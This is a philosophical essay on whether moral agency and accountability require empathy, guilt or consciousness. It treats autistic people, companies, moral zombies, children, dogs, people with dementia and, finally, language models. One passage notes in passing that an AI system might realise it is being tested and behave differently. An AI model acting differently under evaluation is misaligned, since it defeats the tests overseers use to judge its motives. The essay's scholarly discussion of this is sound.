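In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett used autism to argue that moral agency doesn't require empathy. This opposes a tradition going back to David Hume, in which morality is based on sympathy. Many autistic people find it difficult to tell what others think and feel, yet some are extremely conscientious. They want to know what they ought to do, work out rules for treating people well, and are troubled to learn that they have hurt someone. Kennett concluded that they are moral agents because they are concerned to act on good reasons, a view closer to Immanuel Kant's than to Hume's. People with psychopathy, who may read others very well, seem to lack this concern.

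Suppose Daniel, who is autistic, jokes about a colleague's weight and doesn't notice that her laugh is forced. When she tells him the next day that the joke hurt her, he is dismayed, apologises and decides never to joke about anyone's body again. He may have an excuse for the joke, because he didn't realise how she would take it. But it would be absurd to exempt him from being held responsible, since she can demand better of him in future and he will try to give it.

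The replies to Kennett mostly accept that people like Daniel are moral agents but dispute her explanation. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) reports Aaltola's argument, which relies on research suggesting that autistic people tend to have low cognitive but high affective empathy, and that people with psychopathy show the opposite pattern. If so, Kennett may have shown only that moral agents don't need cognitive empathy. Aaltola concludes that they need affective empathy instead.

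Semler doubts that this follows. People with psychopathy may be moral agents who understand morality but behave badly, or who lack the motivation to behave well. If they aren't moral agents, the reason may be some other deficit, such as the problems with governing themselves rationally that Semler mentions in the longer discussion in her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025). So comparing two groups that differ in many ways can't show which difference matters. Averages are also a poor guide to any one person, and autistic people vary a great deal.

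The philosopher Victoria McGeer agreed with Kennett about empathy but thought Kennett gave reason too much credit, because the conscientiousness of some autistic people seems to come from a strong emotional need for order, as when someone is upset by a broken rule.

Kennett's argument works well against any requirement that participants be good at reading others, since Daniel is bad at it and makes up for this by listening. It is weaker against a requirement that they care, because Daniel plainly does. It also can't show that someone could participate without feeling anything, because Daniel is dismayed when he learns what he did.

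### The argument from guilt

Some philosophers think that the feeling an accountable agent needs is guilt. Their argument has three premises:

1. Holding someone accountable means addressing a demand to him through attitudes such as resentment.
2. It makes sense to address such a demand only to someone who can make the same demand of himself.
3. People make that demand of themselves by being prone to guilt or remorse when they fail to meet it.

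It follows that someone who is incapable of guilt is not accountable. This doesn't exempt a person who is capable of guilt but feels none about a particular act. But if guilt must be felt, the conclusion exempts every agent that has no feelings.

The first premise comes from communicative theories of blame, and those who think blame can simply be a protest will reject it. The second is Darwall's requirement that responsible agents be able to hold themselves responsible.

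The third premise seems the most doubtful. Imagine a surgeon who learns that she left a swab inside a patient. She judges that she was careless, tells the patient, pays for the second operation and changes how she counts swabs, all without feeling any guilt. She seems to have held herself to account by judgement and action alone.

Knudsen (2025), in *Groups and Second-Person Competence*, gives two reasons for keeping the requirement despite this objection. The first is that writers on the subject widely assume it, which won't persuade anyone who doubts the requirement. The second is that guilt and concern for others are closely connected. If the surgeon cares about her patient and sees that she has harmed him, we would expect her concern to turn into something like guilt, so her calm is disturbing because it suggests that she never cared.

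This second reason is plausible, but it makes guilt a sign of concern rather than an additional requirement. If the surgeon could show her concern in some other way, the patient might come to think of her as unusual rather than cold. So unless concern for others must itself be felt, the argument from guilt cannot show that participants must have feelings.

### Can a company be sorry?

People often demand apologies from companies and often get them. Suppose a firm makes a cot with a faulty catch, and a child breaks her arm. Her parents may blame the designer or the managing director, but they may also blame the firm itself, especially if the warnings got lost between departments and no single employee did much wrong.

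Some defenders of corporate responsibility, such as Christian List and Philip Pettit, set conditions that don't mention feelings. In their 2017 paper *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess granted for the sake of argument that a full moral agent must be capable of guilt and indignation, and argued that a company could meet even this requirement. Their argument assumes that companies can be agents with beliefs and desires of their own.

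They ask what guilt does. A person who feels guilty recognises that she has done wrong, keeps coming back to it, wants to put it right, accepts that others may reproach her, and is less likely to do it again. The cot maker could have a state that functions in the same way. Its board might find that the firm had ignored complaints about the catch. That finding might lead the firm to recall the cots, pay the family, admit the fault publicly and change its testing, and the matter might stay on the agenda until all this was done. The firm could also have a counterpart of indignation. If a supplier had hidden a defect in the catches, the firm would treat the supplier as having wronged it, demand an explanation and perhaps end the contract.

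This is different from issuing a statement to protect the share price. To tell the two apart, the parents could look at how the firm acts when nobody is watching and an honest admission would be expensive. They would use much the same evidence to judge whether a person's remorse was real.

Still, the parents might feel that something essential is missing. Guilt means something to the person wronged partly because it hurts. If the firm followed its procedures perfectly but nobody there cared about the child, its apology would seem hollow. Björnsson and Hess would say that the hurt matters because of its effects, such as making wrongdoing hard to ignore, and that a firm can produce those effects in other ways.

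I think the parents could be dissatisfied for either of two reasons. They may suspect that the firm is only protecting itself, in which case a costly and persistent effort to put things right should reassure them. Or they may want someone to suffer over what happened, and no amount of good conduct by the firm would provide that.

Companies are also an imperfect test of whether an agent can do without feeling. As Semler points out, a company has conscious members, and someone who thinks moral agency requires consciousness can say that those members are what makes the company a moral agent. The safety manager's horror at reading the accident report may have put the matter on the agenda. We don't know whether the firm's version of guilt would work without conscious members.

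### Claims on a group

Even if a company can regret what it did, it may not be able to respond to what Darwall calls second-personal reasons, which depend on someone having a claim on it. Suppose you are standing on a man's foot and he asks you to move. You do, but later you tell him that you didn't know what to do until you remembered a principle from a moral philosophy class. Knudsen thinks the man would feel slighted, because he had already given you a reason to move.

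Knudsen argues that an agent can respond properly to such claims only if it can sympathise with others, act on that sympathy, and judge its own conduct through attitudes such as guilt. By sympathy he means, roughly, understanding what someone's situation is like for her and having feelings and inclinations that aim at her good. Being able to act on sympathy is a separate condition. If kidnappers tie a man to a chair and torture his friend, he may be desperate to help, but nobody could hold him accountable for not helping.

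Knudsen applies this mainly to groups with no formal way of making decisions, such as train passengers who see a gang attack someone in their carriage. A victim who shouts for help seems to be making a claim on all of them, because no single passenger could stop the gang. Knudsen argues that the passengers can respond as a group if they have and exercise the required capacities jointly. They would do this if they caught one another's eye, saw that the others were alarmed too, and got up together, each adjusting to what the rest were doing, but not if each just felt sorry for the victim and stared at their phone.

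The passengers' sympathy consists of what individual passengers feel, so their case shows that a group can respond to a claim without a board or a chairman, but not that an agent can do so without feeling. The cot maker does have a decision-making procedure, and Knudsen says that someone who demands an apology from a company is fully satisfied only if the company's own procedure takes up the demand. But it is hard to see how a procedure could have feelings aimed at anyone's good. Defenders of corporate responsibility could keep the inclination to help and drop feelings from the definition of sympathy, as Björnsson and Hess drop them from guilt.

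### Moral zombies

An agent with no conscious members would be a clearer test. Philosophers call a being phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, and sentient if some of its experiences feel good or bad. According to Kenneth Himma, the standard view is that a moral agent must be able to deliberate rationally and recognise moral requirements, and that both abilities depend on consciousness. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) discuss his account in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*.

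Véliz defends a version of this view using the philosophical zombie, an imaginary physical copy of a human being that behaves exactly like one but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, keep some promises and betray some friends, but would never feel empathy or remorse. Véliz argues that such a creature could do harm, as a hurricane can, but could not be a moral agent. She thinks the same is true of algorithms.

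Véliz's main argument is that a moral agent must act for moral reasons, and that a consideration can be a reason for someone only if it matters to her. Nothing matters to a being that can't feel. It might have a list of weighted "values", but it wouldn't value anything on the list. Véliz also thinks that one must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it. If a zombie is standing on a woman's foot and moves when she says it hurts, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason the woman gave.

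Ordinary experience of pleasure and pain gives people what she calls an internal moral lab. When they consider doing something that would injure someone, they imagine the injury and flinch. She doesn't require them to have felt the very pain they would cause. Someone who has never given birth can still feel for a woman in labour.

Some of her other points depend on the kind of system she had in mind in 2021. For instance, she says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, because it can only carry out the task its programmers set. Language model agents often change their plans when a user objects, so this is no longer a safe generalisation about how such systems behave. Her argument about feeling is unaffected, because she would say the same of a zombie that changed its plans as readily as a human.

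### Semler's reply

Semler, by contrast, argues that a moral agent doesn't need phenomenal consciousness. She lists four things it does need: moral concepts, moral understanding, the ability to act intentionally and responsiveness to moral reasons. She argues that none of these requires phenomenal consciousness. They do require access consciousness, which means that information in one part of the agent's mind is available for uses such as memory and reasoning, but a zombie would have that too.

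Intentional action requires beliefs and desires, and many of these have no particular feel. A woman who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but she need not have any experience of believing it. Similarly, a teacher who wants a marker to write on the whiteboard need not feel a yearning for it.

As for moral concepts, Semler accepts that a being that never felt pain would lack part of the concept of pain. But it could know that those in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave and that causing it is bad. She thinks this is enough to know what one owes them. The thesis adds that people often understand moral matters they haven't fully experienced. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand that being one matters morally, and a man shouldn't be able to excuse himself by saying he can't understand what women face at work because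 he isn't a woman.

Semler takes her account of moral understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. These are abilities to reason, and it isn't obvious that they require conscious experience.

Véliz says that an agent must "feel the pull" of moral reasons. Semler replies that people usually reason this way, but that doing so may not be necessary. People sometimes do the right thing without feeling drawn to it, or while their feelings pull the other way. If an agent believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right and therefore helps, Semler sees no reason to deny that it acted for a moral reason or deserves credit.

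Her examples are limited because they all involve people who have feelings at other times. The traveller's belief about Switzerland may not feel like anything, but she is looking forward to her holiday. In the thesis, Semler says that once we have found beliefs and desires that involve no experience, we can imagine a being that has only states of this kind. Perhaps we can, but the fact that some of a being's beliefs and desires involve no experience doesn't show that all of them could. Someone who agrees with Véliz could say that unfelt desires count as desires because of their connections to things the person does feel.

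### A sense of justice

The political philosopher John Rawls thought that being a free and equal member of society took two "moral powers": a capacity for a sense of justice, and a capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of what is good for oneself. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) build on this account in *Artificial Persons*, arguing that a being without sentience could have both powers. They don't think that any present AI system has either.

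The sense of justice is closer to accountability. Someone who has it understands fair terms of cooperation, can apply them to particular cases, and acts because of them rather than merely in line with them. Understanding and applying principles seem to require reasoning, while acting because of them seems more likely to require feeling.

On Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's reading, Rawls needed this last part to exclude people who keep to fair terms only while it suits them. Two hostile religious groups might tolerate each other because neither is strong enough to win, but the peace would end as soon as one of them was. Others can't rely on such people when circumstances change, however warmly they feel about fairness in the meantime. On their reading, acting from principle means having a robust disposition to keep to it, even when breaking it would benefit the agent, and a being that felt nothing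 could have that disposition.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that people can't be certain of their own motives, let alone other people's, so it would be unfair to demand proof of an AI system's motives. In principle, researchers could learn more about the system's motives than about a person's. They could put the system in many situations in which being fair meant giving something up, or alter its internal workings to see which considerations affect its decisions. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a system might realise it was being tested and behave differently.

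Robustness doesn't seem to be enough, though. They suggest that an artificial system's commitment might be made robust by, among other things, software that monitors its proposed actions and blocks the bad ones. But suppose a man writes insulting letters to his neighbours, and his wife quietly takes them all out of the postbox. His neighbours can rely on never receiving an insult from him, but he isn't acting from respect for them. The disposition has to work through the agent's own grasp of the reasons, just as Jones's ordinary deliberation, rather than Black's readiness to interfere, had to explain what Jones did. Even with this addition, the account doesn't mention feelings.

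Part of Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's argument is specific to Rawls, who wanted an account of citizenship that people with very different philosophies could accept. Some philosophers think that to desire something is to be disposed to enjoy getting it, while others think it is to be disposed to bring it about. Because this is controversial, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that Rawls's account can't assume that desires must involve experience. That may be a good reason for a state not to make sentience a condition of citizenship, but it doesn't give Carla any reason to believe that an unfeeling Hugh could really be sorry.

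In *Robots and reactive attitudes*, Antill (2024) argues that a sufficiently sophisticated AI could be an appropriate object of reactive attitudes such as love, and so of moral concern, even if it were not conscious. This would be significant because Strawson counted reciprocal love between adults among the attitudes that belong to the participant stance. But showing that such an AI was also a fit target of resentment would take a further argument, since people love newborn babies without resenting them, although that is a different kind of love.

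### Where they disagree

Véliz and Semler both think that a moral agent must understand moral considerations and act on them as reasons. Véliz also thinks that nothing can matter to a being that can't feel, which Semler rejects. Semler, Björnsson and Hess, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar all hold that something matters to an agent if it plays the right part in what the agent notices, decides and does. For Véliz, something could play that part perfectly and still not matter to an agent that can't feel.

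It is hard to find evidence that would settle whether an agent must have feelings to respond to another's pain. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they can surely understand someone who asks them to get off her foot. So one needn't have felt physical pain to respond to another person's. But these people know fear, grief and disappointment, and Véliz could say that they draw on those. Every human being we could test has felt something. A zombie would have no feelings, but by definition it would behave just as a human being does, so watching it wouldn't help.

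I find Véliz's premise more convincing for some kinds of mattering than others. It is hard to see how the comfort of a warm bath could matter to a being that had never felt comfort, but easier to see how the truth of a theorem could. Concern for other people seems to lie between the two. A person usually wants a friend to be all right, and the friend's feelings are a large part of that, but the person's own feelings are not.

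### Sanctions that nobody feels

An agent that is held accountable can face sanctions as well as demands. Véliz says that locking a robot in a cell would be only for show, because losing one's freedom punishes only someone who values it. If she is right, nobody can punish an agent that feels nothing.

Sanctions would not burden such an agent, so the argument from fairness would give no reason to exempt it from them. But their only point would be to change what the agent did next.

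Sanctions can do that without making the agent suffer. A large fine may make the cot maker more careful, although only its owners and employees will mind about the money. People could also stop trusting an unfeeling agent, give its work to someone else, or demand that it explain itself and repair the damage. Semler thinks it could deserve praise too, though it would be a mistake to praise it in order to make it happy. An agent like this would be accountable in a reduced sense. Whether anyone could rightly resent it depends on what resentment involves. If Rosen is right that resentment includes the thought that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer, resenting such an agent would be out of place.

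A defender of unfeeling agents might say that they could be punished. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that a being without sentience could have aims of its own, such as learning as much as it can, and that its life would go worse if it failed to achieve them. Preventing it from learning would then make its life go worse. Véliz would answer that the being doesn't value learning, which is the same disagreement as before.

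Formosa and colleagues think that a limited kind of moral agency may be possible without consciousness, but that only a conscious being can have moral claims on others. An unfeeling agent could then wrong people but couldn't be wronged, the reverse of an infant's position. It could tell a man who kicked a dog that he ought to be ashamed, but if he kicked the agent, it would have no complaint on its own behalf.

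## Partial participants: children, animals and people with impaired capacities

Parents hold children responsible long before the children have all the capacities that philosophers think responsibility requires. A father whose five-year-old daughter has scribbled in her brother's library book may ask, "How do you think your brother feels?" and wait for her to answer, although he knows she has only a dim idea. If he treated the scribbling only as damage to be repaired, she would probably take longer to see what was wrong with it.

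This is odd if blame suits only people who already understand it, because the father seems to be asking for something his daughter can't yet give. Strawson described parents as shifting gradually between the two stances, but he didn't explain why holding a child responsible should help make her responsible. McGeer (2018), in *Scaffolding Agency*, calls her account of the reactive attitudes "proleptic", which means treating something as already true in anticipation of its becoming true. The father treats his daughter as slightly more capable than she is, and with luck she becomes that capable.

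### Could he have left on time?

McGeer and the philosopher Philip Pettit think something similar happens among adults. They start from what they call the hard problem of responsibility. When people blame someone for ignoring a reason, they assume she was able to respond to it. The problem is to explain in what sense she was able to, given that she didn't.

Suppose Owen, who is sixteen, has promised to collect his little sister Ruth from her swimming lesson at six. At a quarter to six, he notices the time while playing a computer game but decides to finish the round. He arrives forty minutes late and finds Ruth crying on the steps. His mother tells him, "You could have left when you said you would."

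It is hard to say what would make this true. Presumably something explains why he went on playing, such as excitement or a child's poor sense of how long forty minutes is. If the explanation is complete, it seems he couldn't have left, given the state he was in. If nothing explains it, his failure seems more like bad luck. Saying that he usually keeps his promises doesn't help much, because his mother is complaining about this one.

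McGeer and Pettit answer that people can respond to reasons in two ways, as Holroyd explains in *Two Ways of Socializing Moral Responsibility*. A person responds directly to reasons he already recognises, but he can also become sensitive to reasons he has been missing, much as an immune system can learn to fight a new disease. He becomes sensitive to them largely through what McGeer and Pettit call an audience, the people whose judgement of him he cares about. The audience need not be present. If Owen had imagined explaining himself to Ruth, finishing the round would have seemed less important.

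On this view, his mother is right if Owen was open to such thoughts at a quarter to six, even though he didn't have one. Her remark may also help make him more reliable. By telling him he could have left, she treats him as someone people can count on, and he may want to live up to that. The following week he thinks of what she would say and turns the game off. After a few months he may think of Ruth on the steps instead. If his family had sighed that he was hopeless and sent somebody else, he would have had less help in becoming reliable. So people partly sustain this capacity in others by treating them as having it.

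A sceptic could raise the hard problem again by asking in what sense Owen could have imagined Ruth's face that evening, given that he didn't. McGeer and Pettit seem to explain what people are doing when they say "You could have" better than they show that the claim is true. But they do identify a real difference between Owen and someone whom no audience could ever influence, and that difference matters for deciding who can take part.

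Their account also leaves unclear whose expectations count. Holroyd points out that a person's actual audience may be uncritical and so teach him nothing. JoJo, the dictator's son, had only his father to impress. If "audience" means the people he could realistically expect to face, he had little capacity to learn that torture was wrong. If it includes anyone who might have got through to him, such as the mother of a man he had killed, he may have had a good deal. The narrower reading matters more to whether it was fair to blame him at the time, and the wider one to whether he was the kind of agent who could take part at all.

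### Alfred's shortlist

The philosopher Manuel Vargas also thinks that the capacity depends on more than the individual, but he emphasises how circumstances can weaken it. One of his examples is stereotype threat, in which reminding people of a stereotype about their group causes stress and makes them perform worse, though psychologists now dispute how strong this effect is. Vargas also doubts that responding to moral reasons is a single ability. Noticing that a friend is upset is quite different from working out that one has a duty to a stranger, and a noisy office might interfere with one but not the other.

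Vargas concludes that someone can be a responsible agent in one setting and not in another. When the surroundings block a person's sensitivity to a moral consideration, that person is not a responsible agent in that respect, which goes further than having an excuse. How much sensitivity a person needs depends on the purpose of holding people responsible, which Vargas takes to be helping them recognise moral considerations and respond to them. The right standard is roughly the one that would best serve this purpose if people used it.

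Holroyd compares the two views using the example of Alfred, who is choosing whom to interview for a philosophy job. The applicants are equally good, but the white men's applications seem outstanding to him, and he shortlists only them. He has never heard of implicit bias and sincerely thinks he has picked the best candidates.

As Holroyd reads him, Vargas would say that people in Alfred's position are not yet responsible for such decisions, because too few of them know about implicit bias or how to reduce it, and blaming them might make them hostile to the norms against it. On the view Holroyd develops from McGeer and Pettit, Alfred may well be responsible, because other people could bring him to see what he missed.

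Holroyd prefers the second view, partly because criticism seems to work. In an experiment by Czopp, Monteith and Mark, people who were confronted about their bias expressed less of it afterwards. Scaife and colleagues found that blame reduced implicit bias no more than a neutral conversation did, but it didn't increase bias either, and participants who were blamed expressed stronger intentions to change. These findings count against Vargas's fear of a backlash. They are weaker evidence that blame makes people more sensitive, since it is easy to intend to do better. A short experiment also can't show what would happen if a whole society adopted a stricter standard.

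One could also object that Alfred's ability to learn later doesn't show that he could have chosen differently when he acted. Holroyd replies that people who reproach Alfred, or are disappointed in him, are reacting to what he did and not just giving him information for next time. This describes how people treat Alfred, but they could be mistaken.

Holroyd's other main argument is that Vargas's view may imply that hardly anyone is responsible, because in almost any situation there is some moral consideration that a person can't see. But Vargas could reply that this inability matters only if the complaint is about that consideration. Nora can be responsible for leaving her neighbour without a lift even if she can't see some other moral consideration.

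Each view seems right about a different question. Vargas gives a good reason to hesitate before blaming Alfred for this shortlist. But if a rejected candidate wrote to him, he could read her letter, look at the applications again and be ashamed of what he found, so it would be strange to say that he can't take part.

### Good effects and training

If blame helps people become responsible, its good effects may seem to be what justifies it. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart held such a view. As Holroyd describes it, people are responsible if praise and blame can influence them, and they deserve blame if blaming them does good. On this view, a teacher might be right to blame a boy who has done nothing wrong if it kept the class quiet.

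Vargas avoids this result by using effects to justify the practice as a whole rather than each act of blame. Penalties make football a better game, but a referee should award one because there was a foul, not because the match has become dull. Similarly, people in Vargas's practice should blame someone only if she was sensitive enough to moral considerations and still showed too little goodwill, which isn't true of the boy in the classroom.

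The effects of the practice still help to determine how sensitive an agent must be to count as responsible. If treating seven-year-olds as fully responsible produced kinder adults, Vargas's standard might favour doing so, even if it was very hard on them. A separate requirement of fairness, like Wallace's, would rule this out. It therefore seems best to say that good effects give people a reason to hold children responsible early, and that fairness limits how harshly they may do it.

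The other objection is that if being able to improve in response to blame makes someone a participant, anything people can train seems to qualify. A dog can learn to stay off the sofa, and developers can train an AI system to stop producing insults.

McGeer and Pettit can reply that being trainable isn't enough. On Holroyd's account of their view, a responsible agent must already respond directly to some reasons, and others extend this ability by getting her to think about what she did and justify it to them. Owen's mother wants him to see that Ruth was cold and frightened. If he does, he will probably also ring a friend when he is running late, although nobody has scolded him for failing to do that. A dog that has learned only to avoid a scolding may climb back on the sofa when its owner goes out.

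This reply doesn't separate all children from all dogs. A one-year-old who stops pulling the cat's tail because her mother shouts is learning much as the dog does. The five-year-old with the library book is somewhere in between, since she already knows what it is like when someone spoils her things, and her father is asking her to use that knowledge.

Treating someone as more capable than she is can also fail. If a man with late-stage dementia swears at his nurse, telling him off won't restore his self-control, and it may frighten him. But underestimating people's capacities does harm too. In *Moral Patiency Partially Grounds Moral Agency*, Behdadi reports Kennett's argument that excluding people with mental illnesses from the practice of holding one another responsible denies them "psychological visibility" and can further weaken their picture of themselves as agents. The philosopher Hanna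 Pickard recommends that clinicians hold patients with disorders of agency responsible without the hurtful feelings that usually go with blame. A nurse might calmly tell a patient that he broke an agreement, ask him why, and make a new one with him.

### Holding others responsible

Taking part in holding one another responsible involves both answering criticism and holding others responsible, and an agent might be better at the second. Behdadi (2021) argues in *The Moral Addressor Account of Moral Agency* that some agents rightly exempt from blame can still take part as moral addressors, the sources of complaints and demands.

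*Blame as participant anger* (Behdadi 2024) begins its argument with two cases. Nour, who is three, is watching her father bake a cake. He promises that she can lick the icing off the beaters, then rinses them out of habit, and she cries at him angrily. Molly, a dog, is resting when a visitor tries to pat her head. She ducks away and licks her nose, and when he keeps reaching for her, she growls and finally snaps at the air. Behdadi suggests that Nour blames her father for breaking a promise and that Molly blames the visitor for his rudeness.

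Shoemaker raises an obvious doubt about this. Babies and bears get angry too, but perhaps only because something is stopping them from getting what they want. Anger like that need not involve blame, as when a man kicks a broken vending machine.

Behdadi thinks we can tell the two kinds of anger apart by what makes them stop. Frustration passes when the obstacle is gone, whereas someone who blames wants some acknowledgement from the offender. So if Nour is blaming her father, she won't be satisfied if he laughs at her or sends her to her room, but she might be if he tells her that he forgot and is sorry. Behdadi cites research in which young children recognised apologies and took people's intentions into account. Dogs also seem to react differently to accidents than to deliberate acts, and they put up with more from puppies than from adult dogs.

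The test works better for Nour than for Molly. Nour's father can apologise without being able to give her the icing, and if the apology calms her, frustration is a poor explanation of her anger. The visitor can show Molly that he has understood only by backing off, which also removes what was bothering her, so her growl might be just a threat. The evidence about accidents is more useful, because an accident can be as annoying as a deliberate slight. But a dog might react less to an accident because it doesn't expect the person to do it again.

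Behdadi also applies the argument to adults with late-stage dementia, and it seems especially important for people who depend on carers. Suppose a man with a severe intellectual disability shouts whenever staff enter his room without knocking. The staff write "agitated" in his notes and ask a doctor about his medication. If they had thought of him as someone who could complain, they might have realised that he was objecting to their coming in without knocking.

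In *Moral Patiency Partially Grounds Moral Agency*, Behdadi goes further, arguing that nobody should take a wholly objective stance towards any being that can be wronged. People who think of someone only as an object of concern tend to miss things they would notice if they imagined him addressing them. The staff would do well to imagine this, but Behdadi says they could do so whatever the man's capacities. Doing so therefore can't show that he is able to blame anyone. A nurse might notice more about a newborn by imagining the baby's complaints, even though the baby has none.

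### Does blaming take the same abilities as answering blame?

McKenna's comparison between a responsible agent and a competent speaker suggests a further objection. If the comparison holds, Nour can blame her father only if she also has the capacities she would need to answer blame herself.

Behdadi concedes that the two roles rest on the same basic capacities, but denies that people must therefore be able to make equal demands on each other. Suppose an adult and a toddler each have to leave a tray of biscuits alone for half an hour. This is much harder for the toddler, so if she takes one, it probably doesn't show disregard for anybody, and it would be unfair to blame her as one would blame the adult. A dog that jumps up at a guest may not understand why the guest is cross, or may understand but be too excited to stop. The toddler and the dog might still be quick to notice when someone has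 mistreated them.

This shows that an agent can be much better placed to blame than to answer blame, but not that she could blame without being able to answer blame at all. If Nour understands that her father broke a promise to her, she probably understands enough for him to hold her to a very easy promise of her own. Behdadi's phrase for toddlers and dogs, "claimant-heavy participants", fits this conclusion because it allows that they can sometimes answer for what they do.

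### Letting animals off the hook

In *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, Delon (2024) worries more about what follows if animals can take part. He discusses a case in Chile in which a vehicle hit a dog on a busy road and another dog wove through traffic to drag it to safety. The philosopher Mark Rowlands thinks animals like the rescuer act for moral reasons, because their emotions respond to things such as another animal's distress. But he doesn't think they are responsible for what they do, because they can't understand or evaluate their motives.

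Delon doubts that Rowlands can easily say both that the dog acted for a moral reason and that it wasn't responsible. On one influential view, people deserve credit for acting out of concern for what actually matters, whether or not they think of it as moral. Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape slavery although he believes he is doing wrong, and readers admire him for it. If this kind of concern is enough for responsibility, and the dog had it, the dog was responsible too. If the dog wasn't responsible, perhaps it wasn't acting for a moral reason in any very interesting sense.

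Those who accept that animals are responsible usually have praise in mind. But if an elephant deserves credit for helping a dying companion, a chimpanzee that kills an infant might deserve blame. Delon fears that thinking of wolves or coyotes as wicked would make people treat them even worse. He cites research by Piazza, Landy and Goodwin, who found that people give less moral standing to animals they see as harmful.

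Delon's proposal for animals uses the distinction between attributability and accountability. We can call a dog brave or bad-tempered, because its conduct shows what it is like, without demanding that it answer to us. Delon thinks it is not enough to say that animals are responsible only to a very small degree, because people are bad at keeping their reactions small, as they show when they lose their temper with young children.

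He also thinks that children, unlike dogs, need others to hold them responsible because they are on the way to becoming responsible adults. In 1993 two ten-year-old English boys, Robert Thompson and Jon Venables, murdered a small child. Rowlands thinks their motives were evil even though the boys were too young to be responsible. Delon suggests that judging children's motives in this way may be part of teaching them to be moral, in which case we can learn little about animals from it.

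Delon's fear that blame could harm wolves doesn't bear on what wolves can do. If animals were fit targets of blame, the possible harm to them would be a reason not to say so, but it wouldn't be a reason to doubt it. His distinction between the senses of responsibility is more useful because it explains how people can admire a dog without expecting it to answer for its conduct.

Delon and Behdadi disagree less than it seems. Both would exempt dogs from most human blame. In earlier work on play among dogs and their relatives, Behdadi argued that these animals hold one another to the rules, and Delon accepts that animals might be accountable to each other without being accountable to us. They seem to disagree more about how people should think of a dog that snaps at a visitor, though the reactions they describe could both occur in the same household. Delon fears that people who see the dog as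 a moral agent will hold the snap against it. Behdadi hopes that people who see the snap as a complaint will look at what the visitor did.

### Who is in a position to complain?

Even if Nour and Molly can blame people, they might lack the standing to do it, as hypocrites do. Suppose Lena often reads her flatmate's messages and then catches him reading hers. He has wronged her, and he may admit it. But if she lectures him about privacy, he can fairly reply that she is in no position to criticize him. She is demanding respect that she doesn't show him, as if she were exempt. If she admitted what she had done and stopped doing it, she could fairly complain again.

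Nour also breaks rules she wants others to keep. She grabs other children's toys and howls when they grab hers. But she isn't a hypocrite in the way Lena is, because she can't yet hold herself to the rule reliably. Adults make the exception for her because the rule is too hard for her. So the usual complaint about hypocrites doesn't show that an agent exempt from blame lacks standing to blame others.

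An agent whom nobody could ever fittingly blame poses a harder problem. Lena can regain her standing by accepting that the rule applies to her, but such an agent couldn't. If people may make a demand only when they are bound by it themselves, the agent would never have the standing to make one, however badly others treated it.

That seems wrong about the man whose carers keep walking in on him without knocking. He has good reason to object whether or not he respects anyone else's privacy, because people can owe him something even if he can't owe them the same thing in return.

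It is less clear that he could blame a stranger on behalf of somebody else. De Mesel and Cuypers think that someone who expresses indignation speaks for people who accept the same demand themselves. If they are right, an agent that couldn't accept any demand as binding on itself couldn't speak for those people. It might therefore have standing to blame those who wrong it, but not those who wrong others.

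### Explanations, questions and mild blame

Agents can have some of these abilities and not others, so it would be a mistake to treat all partial participants the same way. Sometimes the right response is an explanation. Nour's father should tell her that he forgot, even if he wouldn't ask her to explain why she drew on the wall. The woman whose mother has dementia and calls her a thief might say, "I haven't taken your purse, but let's look for it." Her mother may not follow or remember the answer, but she has made an accusation, and it would be rather insulting for her daughter to respond by telling the nurse that she is confused today.

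Others can answer a question about what they did before they are ready for serious blame. The girl with the library book may be able to say that she spoiled her brother's book because she was cross with him. Her father can then explain why that wasn't a good reason, which he could hardly do with a puppy.

Holroyd argues that it is a mistake to think of responsible agents only as people who deserve praise or blame, because there are other ways to hold them responsible. Miranda Fricker suggests disappointment as a response to someone whose culture made it hard for him to see that he was doing wrong. Blame may be fair only if he should have known better, but disappointment need not depend on this. Owen's mother could be disappointed in him for being late without being as angry as she would be with his father for being just as late.

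*Moral Appraisal for Everyone*, a paper on how to judge neuroatypical people, proposes a "Reasonable Expectations Account", in which we judge someone by whether she responds to the reasons we can reasonably expect her to respond to. This avoids holding everyone to the standard of a typical adult. But if McGeer and Pettit are right, what someone can do depends partly on what others already expect of her. Suppose a man with a mild intellectual disability takes ten pounds from his housemate's drawer. His support worker could quietly replace the money, or she could tell him that his housemate is upset and ask him what he is going to do about it. If she always replaces the money, she may never find out whether he could have paid it back.

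## Do language models respond to moral reasons?

Fischer and Ravizza imagine an interviewer who finds out whether someone recognises reasons by asking him about one situation after another. Researchers can now interview a language model in much the same way, and in some ways more easily than a person. They can put a case to the model a hundred times and change a single detail, and each conversation starts afresh, so earlier answers don't influence later ones.

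Suppose a hospital uses a language model agent to clear out old files, and the agent is about to delete a patient's record. To test the agent's receptivity to reasons, a researcher could add that the patient is still waiting for an operation. This is a reason to keep the record, so a receptive agent should become less likely to delete it. She could also reword the instructions or list the files in a different order, which should make no difference. To test reactivity, she could ask the agent what ought to happen to the record and compare its answer with what it does when it can delete files.

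### Good answers and good reasons

Haas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Nature* that good answers to moral questions don't show that a model is responding to moral reasons. They distinguish moral performance (giving morally appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving such answers because of morally relevant considerations), according to UAB Reporter (2026), a news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy. May doesn't believe that current AI systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might.

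According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers can't easily tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. Suppose a father asks whether he may read his teenage daughter's diary. The model replies that he shouldn't, because she is entitled to some privacy and would stop trusting him if she found out. Those are good reasons, but many people have given them on advice pages. The model may have produced them because replies to worried parents usually contain them, in which case the reasons may have had nothing to do with its verdict.

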